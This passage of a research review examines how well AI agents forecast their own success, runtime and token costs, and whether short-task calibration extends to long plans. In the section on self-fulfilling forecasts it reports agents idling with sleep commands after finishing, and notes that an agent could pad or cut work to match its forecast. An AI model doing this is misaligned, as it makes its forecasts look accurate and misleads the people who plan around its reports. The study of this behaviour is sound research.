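In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely the next step was to turn up useful information, which can easily happen even in an attempt that fails. To test whether this wording explained the poor early results, Li and colleagues gave one of the models two other prompts, both asking for the chance that the current line of work would lead to the correct final answer. Confidence was again only weakly informative early on and much more informative at the end.

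The prompt's wording matters more for calibration. Li and colleagues report a mean confidence of 77% halfway through attempts, only 31% of which succeeded. These figures probably come from the main prompt. If so, they overstate the agents' overconfidence about the task, because an agent could correctly expect 77% of its searches to be useful and still answer most questions wrongly.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. The agent's initial confidence of 70% referred to a search for headmasters who became ambassadors, which it soon gave up. It then tried headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and finally combined the two clues, by which time its confidence had dropped to 55%. The combined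 search led it to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%.

Li and colleagues counted the switches by searching the logs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked this method against 200 logs they had labelled by hand, and found that it almost never flagged a switch where there was none but missed about a quarter of the real ones. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

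Difficult questions could cause both more switching and worse estimates. Li and colleagues checked this for one model, GLM-4.7, by dividing the BrowseComp questions into easy, medium and hard groups according to how many of the eight attempts succeeded. In all three, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

This is good evidence that confidence becomes informative late in a run, but weaker evidence that switching is the reason. Nobody can identify a run's last switch until the run is over, and the steps after it are closer to the end than the steps before it. An agent that has just found the answer would judge its success better whether or not it had changed direction earlier.

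The results on coding also make it unlikely that switching is the whole explanation. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues point out that agents switched less often there than on BrowseComp. But 50% of TerminalBench runs contained a switch, compared with 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, where early confidence was also a poor predictor of success. The comparison isn't exact, because the AUROC figures for the research questions leave out runs of fewer than 11 steps, which probably contained fewer switches.

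Li and colleagues compared two ways of using low confidence to decide when to intervene. In the first, a method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent stops to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80% during a run. In the second, the agent finishes, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts again with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers for both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

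The error rates help explain why. About 62% of all attempts failed. Among those with confidence below 80% halfway through, 68% failed, so low confidence at that point added little information. Among those below 80% at the end, 95% failed. Waiting until the end is practical for a question that takes thirty searches, but a company can't carry out a six-month plan several times and keep the best result.

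### Hard tasks and failing runs

Even if confidence reported partway through a run has a respectable AUROC, it may reflect little about how that run is going. AUROC compares successes with failures across a whole set of tasks, so an agent can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two repair tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A forecaster who gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance and every attempt at the second a 10% chance gets an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any of the runs. Within either task, the forecasts are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5.

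They then measured how well they could predict which attempts at the same task would fail. They trained statistical models on features of the logs, such as error messages and repeated actions, rather than using the agents' stated confidence. On about 80,000 runs by three Llama models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at about 0.50 up to the twentieth turn. Across tasks, forecasts based only on how often the model failed each task had an AUROC above 0.94 in both sets of runs.

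Knowing that a task is hard helps in deciding whether to start it, but doesn't help in deciding whether to continue if the earlier estimate already took the difficulty into account. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping runs early began to help only when the AUROC, measured among runs of the same task, reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Each model in Barkan and colleagues' study attempted each task only once, so their data can't show how much of the models' discrimination between success and failure came from recognising hard tasks. Li and colleagues separated their results by difficulty, which removes much of this effect, and the AUROC just before the last switch was then close to chance.

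Results for "halfway" are also hard to use in practice, because Kaddour and Li and their colleagues measured progress as a share of the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is going on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore counted turns from the start, as Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls. Someone supervising a plan can ask for an estimate after two weeks, but can't know whether that is 4% or 8% of the way through.

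### Scoring a sequence of forecasts

An agent that reports its confidence at every step makes a series of forecasts about a single outcome. The correct forecast at each step is the share of runs that would succeed if one restarted the agent many times from that point. This share can rise or fall as the agent finds evidence or makes mistakes.

In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn that the usual measures can make a badly scaled sequence of forecasts look acceptable. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if an agent turns every 30% into 90% and every 40% into 95%. ECE and the Brier score respond to this change, but researchers often apply them to a single number for each run, such as the last, lowest or average forecast. This can hide errors in the rest of the sequence.

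Averaging an agent's reports can even reward it for exaggerating. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at the start, and evidence found along the way moves it to either 80% or 20%. An honest agent's two reports average 65% in the good case and 35% in the bad one. If the agent exaggerates its second report to 100% or 0%, the averages become 75% and 25%, which are closer to the 80% and 20% that the evidence supports. The expected Brier score of the average improves from 0.1825 to 0.1625.

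The solution is to score every report separately and add up the results:

w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y).

Here F₁ to F_T are the reports, Y is the outcome, and the weights w are positive numbers set in advance. S is a score that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. The longer paper, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), proves that an agent gets the best expected total only by reporting the correct probability at every step. In the example, with equal weights, the honest agent has an average Brier score of 0.205 and the exaggerating agent has 0.225, so the honest agent now does better.

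On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the model Gemma 4 31B nearly always reported a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating these reports changed the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the noise. But it improved a score of the form above, with S as the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, by 43 standard errors. The raw reports scored far worse than a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The recalibrated reports scored barely better, so they contained almost no information about which runs would succeed. The logarithmic score penalises near-certainty about a failed run very heavily, which probably explains much of the improvement.

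Leaving out unfinished runs causes another error, which would be worse for long plans. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the step limit before there was an outcome. The usual measures exclude such runs. The unfinished runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, but the agent's confidence was almost the same in both. An evaluation that excludes them tests the agent mainly on the jobs that went quickly. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its agents' forecasts only by the plans they had completed.

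### Asking again early in a long plan

Two weeks into a six-month plan, an agent that is on schedule has done about 8% of the work. The nearest measurement on short tasks is for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, where confidence at 10% of the run had an AUROC of about 0.56 (0.5 is chance). A company should therefore give an updated estimate at that point little more weight than the original one. A rise from 75% to 85% is little evidence that the plan is going well, because the Sonnet models' confidence also rose on tasks they failed. A drop to 50% may only mean that a different copy of the model answered, or that the question drew attention to problems. Training agents on the eventual outcomes of their runs can make their step-by-step confidence more informative, as Hathidara found, but long plans provide few outcomes to train on.

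An agent's behaviour may be a better guide to whether it will succeed than its stated confidence. Li and colleagues had another model read GLM-4.7's unfinished logs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. The second model's warnings had an AUROC of 0.62 at 10% of the run and 0.68 halfway, compared with 0.56 at both points for GLM-4.7's own confidence. This was a small test on one model and one set of questions, and some of the advantage may come from recognising hard questions.

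A long plan also produces finished parts along the way, which most of these short runs did not. After two weeks, the agent in the product plan might have a working prototype. Testing it would give the company better evidence than another probability from the agent, and the company could also compare the result with the agent's forecast for the prototype.

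## Experiments on forecasting running time and token use

Before approving a six-month plan, a company will also want to know how long the work will take and what it will cost. Agents often get these forecasts wrong too, but the direction of the error depends on what they are forecasting. They tend to be optimistic about their chance of success, and they understate the number of tokens they will use, but they usually overstate their running time, which is a cautious error. One correction for optimism therefore won't fix all three forecasts. A company that knows an agent's probabilities are 30 percentage points too high still can't tell whether to lengthen or shorten the agent's schedule.

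Forecasts of time and tokens are easier to score than probabilities in one respect, because a single run can show an error. If an agent forecasts an hour and finishes in twenty minutes, its forecast was three times the actual time. Researchers usually express these errors as ratios because the tasks take anywhere from a few seconds to several hours.

### How far off the time forecasts are

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 small jobs, such as summarising a text, fixing a bug or writing a short program. Each model forecast how long each job would take and then did it. The jobs typically took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median ratio of forecast to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o.

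Two small open-weight models, which Garikaparthi ran on local hardware, erred in the other direction, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. This may be partly because they ran more slowly. Garikaparthi points out that writing 200 tokens can take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and that the prompt contains no information about which machine the model is running on. A model can therefore judge the amount of work correctly and still get the time wrong.

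Changing how much the model reasons has a similar effect. GPT-5's median ratio was 7.8 when it reasoned as little as possible and 3.8 when it reasoned at length. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the longer runs coming closer to forecasts that were already too long, rather than to GPT-5 learning to judge its own speed.

Garikaparthi also tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o as agents on six tasks with several steps, such as building a web page or a set of tests. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds. Five of its forecasts were about 6 to 10 times too long, and the other was 26 times too long. Garikaparthi summarises the errors on these tasks as 5 to 10 times, but that range doesn't fit GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks. Four of its runs lasted just over ten minutes, and its forecasts for three of those were too short, at 0.4 to 0.8 times the actual duration. The four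 durations were within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that the runs hit a time limit. An agent that is failing may carry on until something stops it, so a forecast that assumes success can easily be too short.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran a much larger test for AgentTime, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program or training a small language model. Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the same agent did the task while a timer outside the sandbox recorded its natural runtime, which is how long it takes with no time limit or requested duration.

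| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical error | Compression exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3 | 3.8 times | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) |

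Fable's forecasts were 1.3 times too long on average, but a typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6. With an error that size, a 30-minute job could be forecast to take 78 minutes or 12. The average ratio is closer to 1 because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in it, while the typical error includes the size of each miss regardless of direction.

Recalibration would remove only part of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing all of Sol's forecasts by 3 would reduce its typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6. The assumption fits Sol fairly well, since it implies that 82% of the forecasts would be too long, and 83% were. The same correction would reduce Fable's typical error only from 2.6 to about 2.5. Some of the remaining error is chance, because each task's runtime comes from a single run, and another run might take more or less time.

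The correction may also be unstable. An earlier post about the project, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, reported that Sol's forecasts on AgentTime were 7 times too long, rather than 3. The difference may come from changes to the tasks or to the averaging method. A company that divided Sol's forecasts by 7 when it should have divided by 3 would schedule less than half the time the work required.

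### Whether forecasts grow with the task

To find out whether the agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime) + error.

The slope β is the compression exponent. At β = 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the task's actual length, and at β = 0 they don't vary with it at all. The exponent doesn't measure average error, since an agent whose forecasts are always three times too long still has an exponent of 1. When a task takes ten times as long, the forecast is about 8 times as long for Sol and Fable, whose exponent is 0.89, and about 13 times as long for Astra, whose exponent is 1.12.

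These results are much better than those from the same researchers' preliminary study on ProgramBench, the benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from scratch. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about 90 minutes for most programs, however long the work took.

| Agent | Mean forecast | Mean runtime | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
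| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 0.19 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 both forecast nearly the same time for every task. When a task took ten times as long, Opus's forecasts rose by a factor of only about 1.7 and GPT-5.5's by about 1.5. GPT-5.5's forecasts look very poor. Opus's look well calibrated because it happened to need about an hour and a half on average, so its usual guess was usually close. An agent that gives every task a 50% chance of success and solves half of them would look well calibrated for the same reason. On programs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's for the same programs.

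The exponents may have risen from about 0.2 to about 1 because the models improved, but the tasks also changed. ProgramBench tasks all ask for the same kind of work, while the 222 AgentTime tasks range from quiz questions that take a minute or two to projects that take hours. An agent might recognise the kind of task and know its usual time, but be unable to tell a long task from a short one of the same kind. Its exponent could then be close to 1 across the whole collection and close to 0 within each benchmark. The AgentTime exponents pool all 18 benchmarks, so they can't rule this out. The exponent among similar tasks is the relevant one for a company choosing between two product plans.

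Garikaparthi tested whether models can tell which of two tasks will take longer. The models were almost always right on random pairs, but one task in these pairs often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then chose 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled as more complex was actually quicker. In one of these 11, writing a professional email took longer than summarising a news article. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 right (18%), while guessing would get about half.

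This shows that GPT-5 relies on how complex a task looks, but not that it is bad at ranking tasks. Garikaparthi picked pairs in which apparent complexity was misleading, so anyone who relied on it would do worse than chance on them, even if it worked well elsewhere. The probability of getting two or fewer right by guessing is 3.3%, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5 was one of four models tested, and the other three scored between 45% and 55%. In several pairs, the two tasks also differed by less than a second in running time.

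The same risk could arise in planning. A plan that sounds dull but includes a long wait for approvals may take longer than one that sounds technically difficult.

### What the forecasts draw on

The forecasts may be long because models learn about durations from text written by and about people. A programmer who needs an afternoon for a job might say so online, but models have rarely read about a model doing the same job in four minutes. If this were the only cause, a model would give the same forecast for itself as for a person.

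Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 4,100 short sessions, how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Small changes in wording had much less effect. For instance, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%.

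The models' estimates therefore do account for their own speed, at least roughly. They predicted that they would be no faster than people on short tasks and about ten times faster on long ones, but that people would do better on tasks that involve operating a computer's desktop. The predicted gap could be much larger than tenfold. Fable estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take it 8 hours and a human 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

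Anyone who asks an agent to schedule a plan should say whether human staff or agents will do the work. Six months of work for human staff may be a very different amount from six months of work for agents, and the agent may not say which it assumed.

In another ProgramBench study, giving Opus 5 and Sol more information didn't make either model's forecasts consistently more accurate. The models made forecasts from the task's text alone, from the text plus the program's documentation, and with access to a sandbox where they could also try things out. Sol's forecast times were already too long, and they grew with each addition. A detailed specification may therefore make an agent more confident in its schedule without making the schedule more accurate.

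Records of past runs look more promising. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents after a run how long it had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The session logs contained many clues, such as file dates and test running times. When these were removed, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The agents could work out the time from evidence but had little sense of it otherwise. An agent making a forecast in a new session has no such evidence about its own speed.

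Garikaparthi tested whether feedback would improve GPT-5's forecasts. GPT-5 forecast five tasks, learned how far off it had been on one of them, and then forecast five new ones. On average, its forecasts were 13 times too long for the first five tasks and 2.3 times too long for the new ones. The new tasks may have been easier to forecast, and ten tasks are too few to say much. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking up the answer instead of asking the model.

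### Forecasts that an agent can make come true

An agent can make its own time forecast come true by choosing when to stop, whereas predicting that a repair will pass hidden tests doesn't help it pass. If the agent forecasts an hour and finishes in twenty minutes, it can spend the other forty rechecking its work or doing nothing. If the hour is nearly up and it hasn't finished, it can hand in what it has. In both cases the forecast will look accurate, whether or not the task needed an hour.

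Some agents can now control their running time well enough to meet a forecast by adjusting how long they work. In the main AgentTime experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the request was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task, and Fable less than twice as long. Astra typically missed a requested duration by a factor of 1.18 and its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9. If it treated a forecast as a target, it could therefore look much better at forecasting than it is.

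Agents that finished on time did not always work until the end. The researchers read the logs of 49 runs in which Astra had used tools and finished on time. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command. The extra time rarely improved the result. For nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent's score was the same for the longest requested time as for the shortest.

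Making the forecast and doing the work in separate sessions avoids this problem. In the first ProgramBench study, the agent had to print its forecast as the first line of its answer and then carry out the task in the same session, so it could have steered towards its own number. There is little sign that it did. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average but stopped after 17.5. Opus 5 later worked on the same benchmark without a forecast in view and still ran for a median of 93 minutes.

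The forecast for a long plan becomes its schedule, so nobody can hide it from the people and agents who carry out the plan. If an agent forecasts six months and delivers in six months, it may have estimated the work well, or it may have padded or cut the work to fit. The company would have to compare what it received with what it ordered before concluding that the forecast was good.

### Why token forecasts are too low

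Token counts don't depend on server speed, so they are a cleaner test of whether an agent can judge the amount of work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents built on eight models forecast their token use on all 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before forecasting, the agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but it was instructed not to attempt the repair. It forecast input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which the model writes. In separate sessions, the same agents attempted each task four times.

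All eight models usually forecast too few tokens. The errors were worst for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. The forecasts also correlated weakly with actual use. The highest correlations were 0.39 for output tokens, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.38 for input tokens, from Kimi K2. Even with a correlation of 0.39, the best straight-line correction would account for only about 15% of the variation in output tokens between tasks.

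Every prompt included a worked example that ended in a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the models' forecasts towards that figure. Bai and colleagues removed the example and repeated the test on the two models that still followed the instructions without it. The underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had apparently improved the forecasts.

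Input tokens are easy to underestimate because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose the first call to the model contains L tokens and each call adds g more. Over n calls, the model reads

nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. If L is 10,000 and g is 2,000, then 20 calls use 580,000 input tokens, while 40 calls use 1.96 million. An agent that expects half as many calls as it makes will underestimate its input by a factor of 3.4. The running time need not grow as fast, since providers can reuse the processing of text that the model has already read. The discount on such text also softens the effect on the bill, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading was still the largest part of the cost for Sonnet 4.5.

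This helps explain how agents could overestimate their time while underestimating their tokens. An agent may overestimate the time each step takes, by assuming it works at a person's speed, and underestimate the number of steps. However, Bai and colleagues used older models than AgentTime did and only one kind of task, and neither experiment had agents estimate both time and tokens, so the contrast could partly reflect differences between the experiments.

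Some of the token error may come from overconfidence about success. All eight models failed 100 of the tasks, and all eight solved another 230. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. An agent that expects to succeed will leave out the tokens spent searching for a solution it never finds. The company would then face both errors at once, since the plans most likely to fail would also be the most likely to exceed their budgets.

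No forecaster could predict a single run exactly. When the same agent repeated a task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. This variation makes individual forecasts less accurate but doesn't explain why most of them were too low.

Human estimates of difficulty would be a poor way to predict token use. Of the repairs that programmers had rated at more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes. An experienced manager's sense of which parts of a plan are hard may therefore be a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use on them.

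Forecasting also costs money. With GPT-5.2, forecasting a task cost less than 6% as much as running it, but with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 it cost more than twice as much as running it. At that price, a company would do better to run a short task and measure the cost. Even an expensive forecast would cost little compared with a six-month plan, so it could be worth paying for if it were accurate.

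### Forecasts of the remaining budget

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates made after work on a task had started. It recorded complete runs, then showed the same model each run up to a given turn, for every turn but the last. The model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. Five models did this in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching for information, software repairs, and managing a simulated warehouse. The budget was in tokens except in the warehouse, where it covered money, time and storage space.

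In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. They did so at every stage of the run, even after seeing part of the work.

The ranges were also poor. On software repairs that succeeded, they contained the true figure 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant and only 6.5% of the time for Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the five. The best result in any setting was 50%. A model can always raise this percentage by giving wider ranges, but wide ranges may be useless. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide on Sokoban, more than 90% of its ranges contained the true figure. But the budget for a whole puzzle was only 2,500 tokens, and the midpoint of the range was typically off by 170%.

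In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents' confidence becomes informative late in a run.

Even so, stopping the agent as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Almost none of the savings came from the search questions, where most runs ended within a few turns. Stopping early could save more on long plans, but stopping a good plan by mistake would also do more damage.

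The warehouse simulation looks most like a six-month plan, since it covers 24 weeks of buying and storing goods. Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple rule that assumes spending will continue at the average rate so far. The models forecast storage space better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often just as good for total cost. The rule had an advantage it wouldn't have in a real company, because every simulation lasted exactly 12 turns. A real plan can run late, and an agent carrying it out would make far more than 12 decisions.

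Training improved the estimates within a setting, but little of the improvement carried over to another. Models trained on either Sokoban or the search questions kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other.

### Forecasts from records of past runs

If agents estimate their own token use badly, a company could forecast it from records of their past runs instead. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a statistical model on such logs to forecast token use in new runs. Their data came from 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six language models. TokenCast predicts how many calls the agent has left and how much text each stretch of work will add, then calculates how many tokens the agent will use rereading that text in every later call.

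They compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts and with three methods originally designed to predict the length of a single response. When forecasting before a run began, TokenCast had an average error 2.2% larger than the best of these alternatives. The comparison is demanding because the best alternative could differ between models and benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that the records added little when the forecaster had seen nothing of the new run.

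Once the agent had completed some calls, TokenCast's error was on average 28% smaller than the best alternative's. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, its average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the run to 80,000 during it. Some of this drop is automatic, because less is left to forecast as the run goes on. But the agent's own forecasts there improved only from 152,000 to 126,000, so TokenCast made better use of what had happened so far.

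TokenCast also estimated its uncertainty more accurately than the agents did. The ranges it gave before a run were meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time and did so 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agents' own ranges. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, averaging 750,000 tokens, but they still did much better on a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. A company that needs a budget limit before work starts would be safer with the wider range, though it is less convenient to plan around.

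These advantages depend on having records of similar work. Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on a separate collection of assistant tasks, without training it on the type of task it had to forecast. Its forecasts of the remaining cost during a run had a 47% larger error than the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than the agents', but few companies will have records of 20 six-month plans.

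## The assumptions needed to extend short-task calibration to long plans

A company with no records of past plans might still try to correct an agent's estimate for a six-month product plan by using its error on bug fixes. This relies on four premises:

1. The same forecaster produces both estimates.
2. The same kind of executor does the work in both cases.
3. Success means the same kind of thing in both cases.
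4. The error changes with the length of the work in a known way.

If all four assumptions hold, the company can calculate a correction. Subtracting the average error on bug fixes requires the stronger assumption that the error doesn't change with task length. That assumption is false even in the simplest model of a long plan.

### The forecaster, the executor and the outcome

The company can largely keep the forecaster the same by using one version of the model, with the same instructions and tools, for the bug fixes and the plan. But it can't give the agent equally complete information for both. An agent can read all the code involved in a repair before forecasting it, but it can't look up what a competitor will do in four months. Its error on repairs comes mostly from misjudging available evidence, while much of its error on the plan may come from events that haven't happened yet.

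The executor is more likely to differ. In most of the experiments on success, a model predicted the work of an agent built on the same model. People may carry out much of a product plan, and newer models may take over the rest before it ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models give longer forecasts for a human professional than for themselves, but no people did the tasks, so the study doesn't measure the error in the forecasts for people. Fable 5.1 overestimates its own running time by a factor of 1.3, but dividing its forecast for a human team by 1.3 could shorten a schedule that was already too tight.

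Short tasks and long plans also differ in what counts as success. A bug fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests, but a working product can still fail because too few people buy it. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of building a working product on time, and a working product has a 40% chance of attracting enough customers. The plan then has a 36% chance of success. The agent's results on bug fixes could reveal an error in its estimate of the first probability, but not the second. The company could ask for the two estimates separately and use the bug-fix results to adjust only the first.

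### How a small error grows over many steps

A plan's length would change the size of the error in the agent's estimate even if everything else matched the short tasks. In the simplest model, a plan has n steps, each about the size of a short task, and all must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent believes the probability is q, the plan's true chance of success is pⁿ and the agent's estimate is qⁿ. The table shows the result when p is 0.90 and q is 0.95.

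| Number of steps | True chance of success | Agent's estimate | Gap | Estimate divided by true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7 points | 15 |

The gap peaks at about 26 points at 13 steps and then shrinks, because both probabilities approach zero. The ratio, however, grows by about 5.6% with every step. Someone who looked only at the gap might think the agent was almost as well calibrated at 50 steps as at one, even though its estimate at 50 is 15 times too high.

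No fixed number of points can correct this error, but a power can. If the agent's estimate for the whole plan is Q = qⁿ, the true chance is

pⁿ = Q^r, where r = ln p / ln q.

The correction no longer depends on the number of steps, so a company could measure r on single steps and use it for a plan of any length. In the example, r is 2.05, so the correction roughly squares the agent's estimate. A plan estimated at 75% has a 55% chance of success, whereas subtracting the 5 points measured on single steps would give 70%.

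Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same model to calculate that an agent's chance of success falls to a given level s after ln s / ln p steps. For s = 50%, that is 6.6 steps at p = 0.90 and 13.5 at p = 0.95, so an agent that estimates its reliability at 0.95 when it is 0.90 expects to get about twice as far as it will. Sinha and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion, since small improvements in reliability also make much longer tasks possible.

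Small errors in measuring p grow in the same way. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 short tasks, Wilson's formula gives a range of about 83% to 94% for its true success rate. Raising both ends to the tenth power gives a range of about 15% to 57% for a ten-step plan. Even if the model were exactly right, a hundred short tasks would leave the plan's chance of success very uncertain.

### Dependent steps, changing risk and recovery

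The formula pⁿ assumes that the steps are independent, that the chance of failure stays constant and that a failed step can't be repaired. Any of these assumptions can be false, which can make the formula's estimate badly wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show how dependence between steps affects a plan's chance of success. In a two-step plan where each step has a 50% chance of success, multiplying the probabilities gives 25%. But if one toss decides both steps and both succeed on heads, the plan succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the plan never succeeds. An estimate of 50% for each step is calibrated in both cases.

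Adding steps widens the range of possible results. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if one shared cause, such as a misunderstanding about what the customer wants, ruins either every step or none. It is 0% if every attempt fails at exactly one step, with each step failing equally often. Real plans are probably closer to the first case because their steps share a goal, a codebase and a team. If so, multiplying the probabilities of the steps underestimates the plan's chance of success.

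Whether risk stays constant is harder to establish. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Dividing an hour's work into six steps wouldn't change the chance of completing it.

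By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had abandoned this view because a more flexible curve suggested that risk falls during a task. With h as the agent's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, the curve gives the chance of success at length t as

0.5^((t/h)^κ).

Risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is lower. The estimates for AI models were around 0.6. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, constant risk gives a 0.1% chance of success and κ = 0.6 gives 6%. The two curves agree at the horizon, so we can't use tasks near that length to tell which is right for a plan far beyond it.

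The apparent fall in risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already noted in 2025. If half of all plans have a 90% chance of surviving each month and the other half have a 10% chance, then on average 50% survive one month, 41% survive two and 36.5% survive three. The monthly risk seems to drop from 50% to 18% and then 11% because the hard plans fail first, though no plan has become safer. A company that knows it has one of the hard plans can't expect its risk to fall.

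Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind that suggest falling risk are equally compatible with risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide some further evidence, and for several leading models they hint at rising risk, but only under assumptions the data can't confirm. Interpreting the curves as risk within a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task taking a human t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. To test it, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths. The assumption looks doubtful for the product plan, because fixing a bug isn't much like the first hour of developing a product.

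Sinha and colleagues did vary the length of a single task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy on individual turns then declined. Even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

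To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Two models with the same accuracy on the first turn could therefore do very differently on the hundredth. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, but the result shows that a test of single steps can miss an important difference in how well forecasters would do on long tasks.

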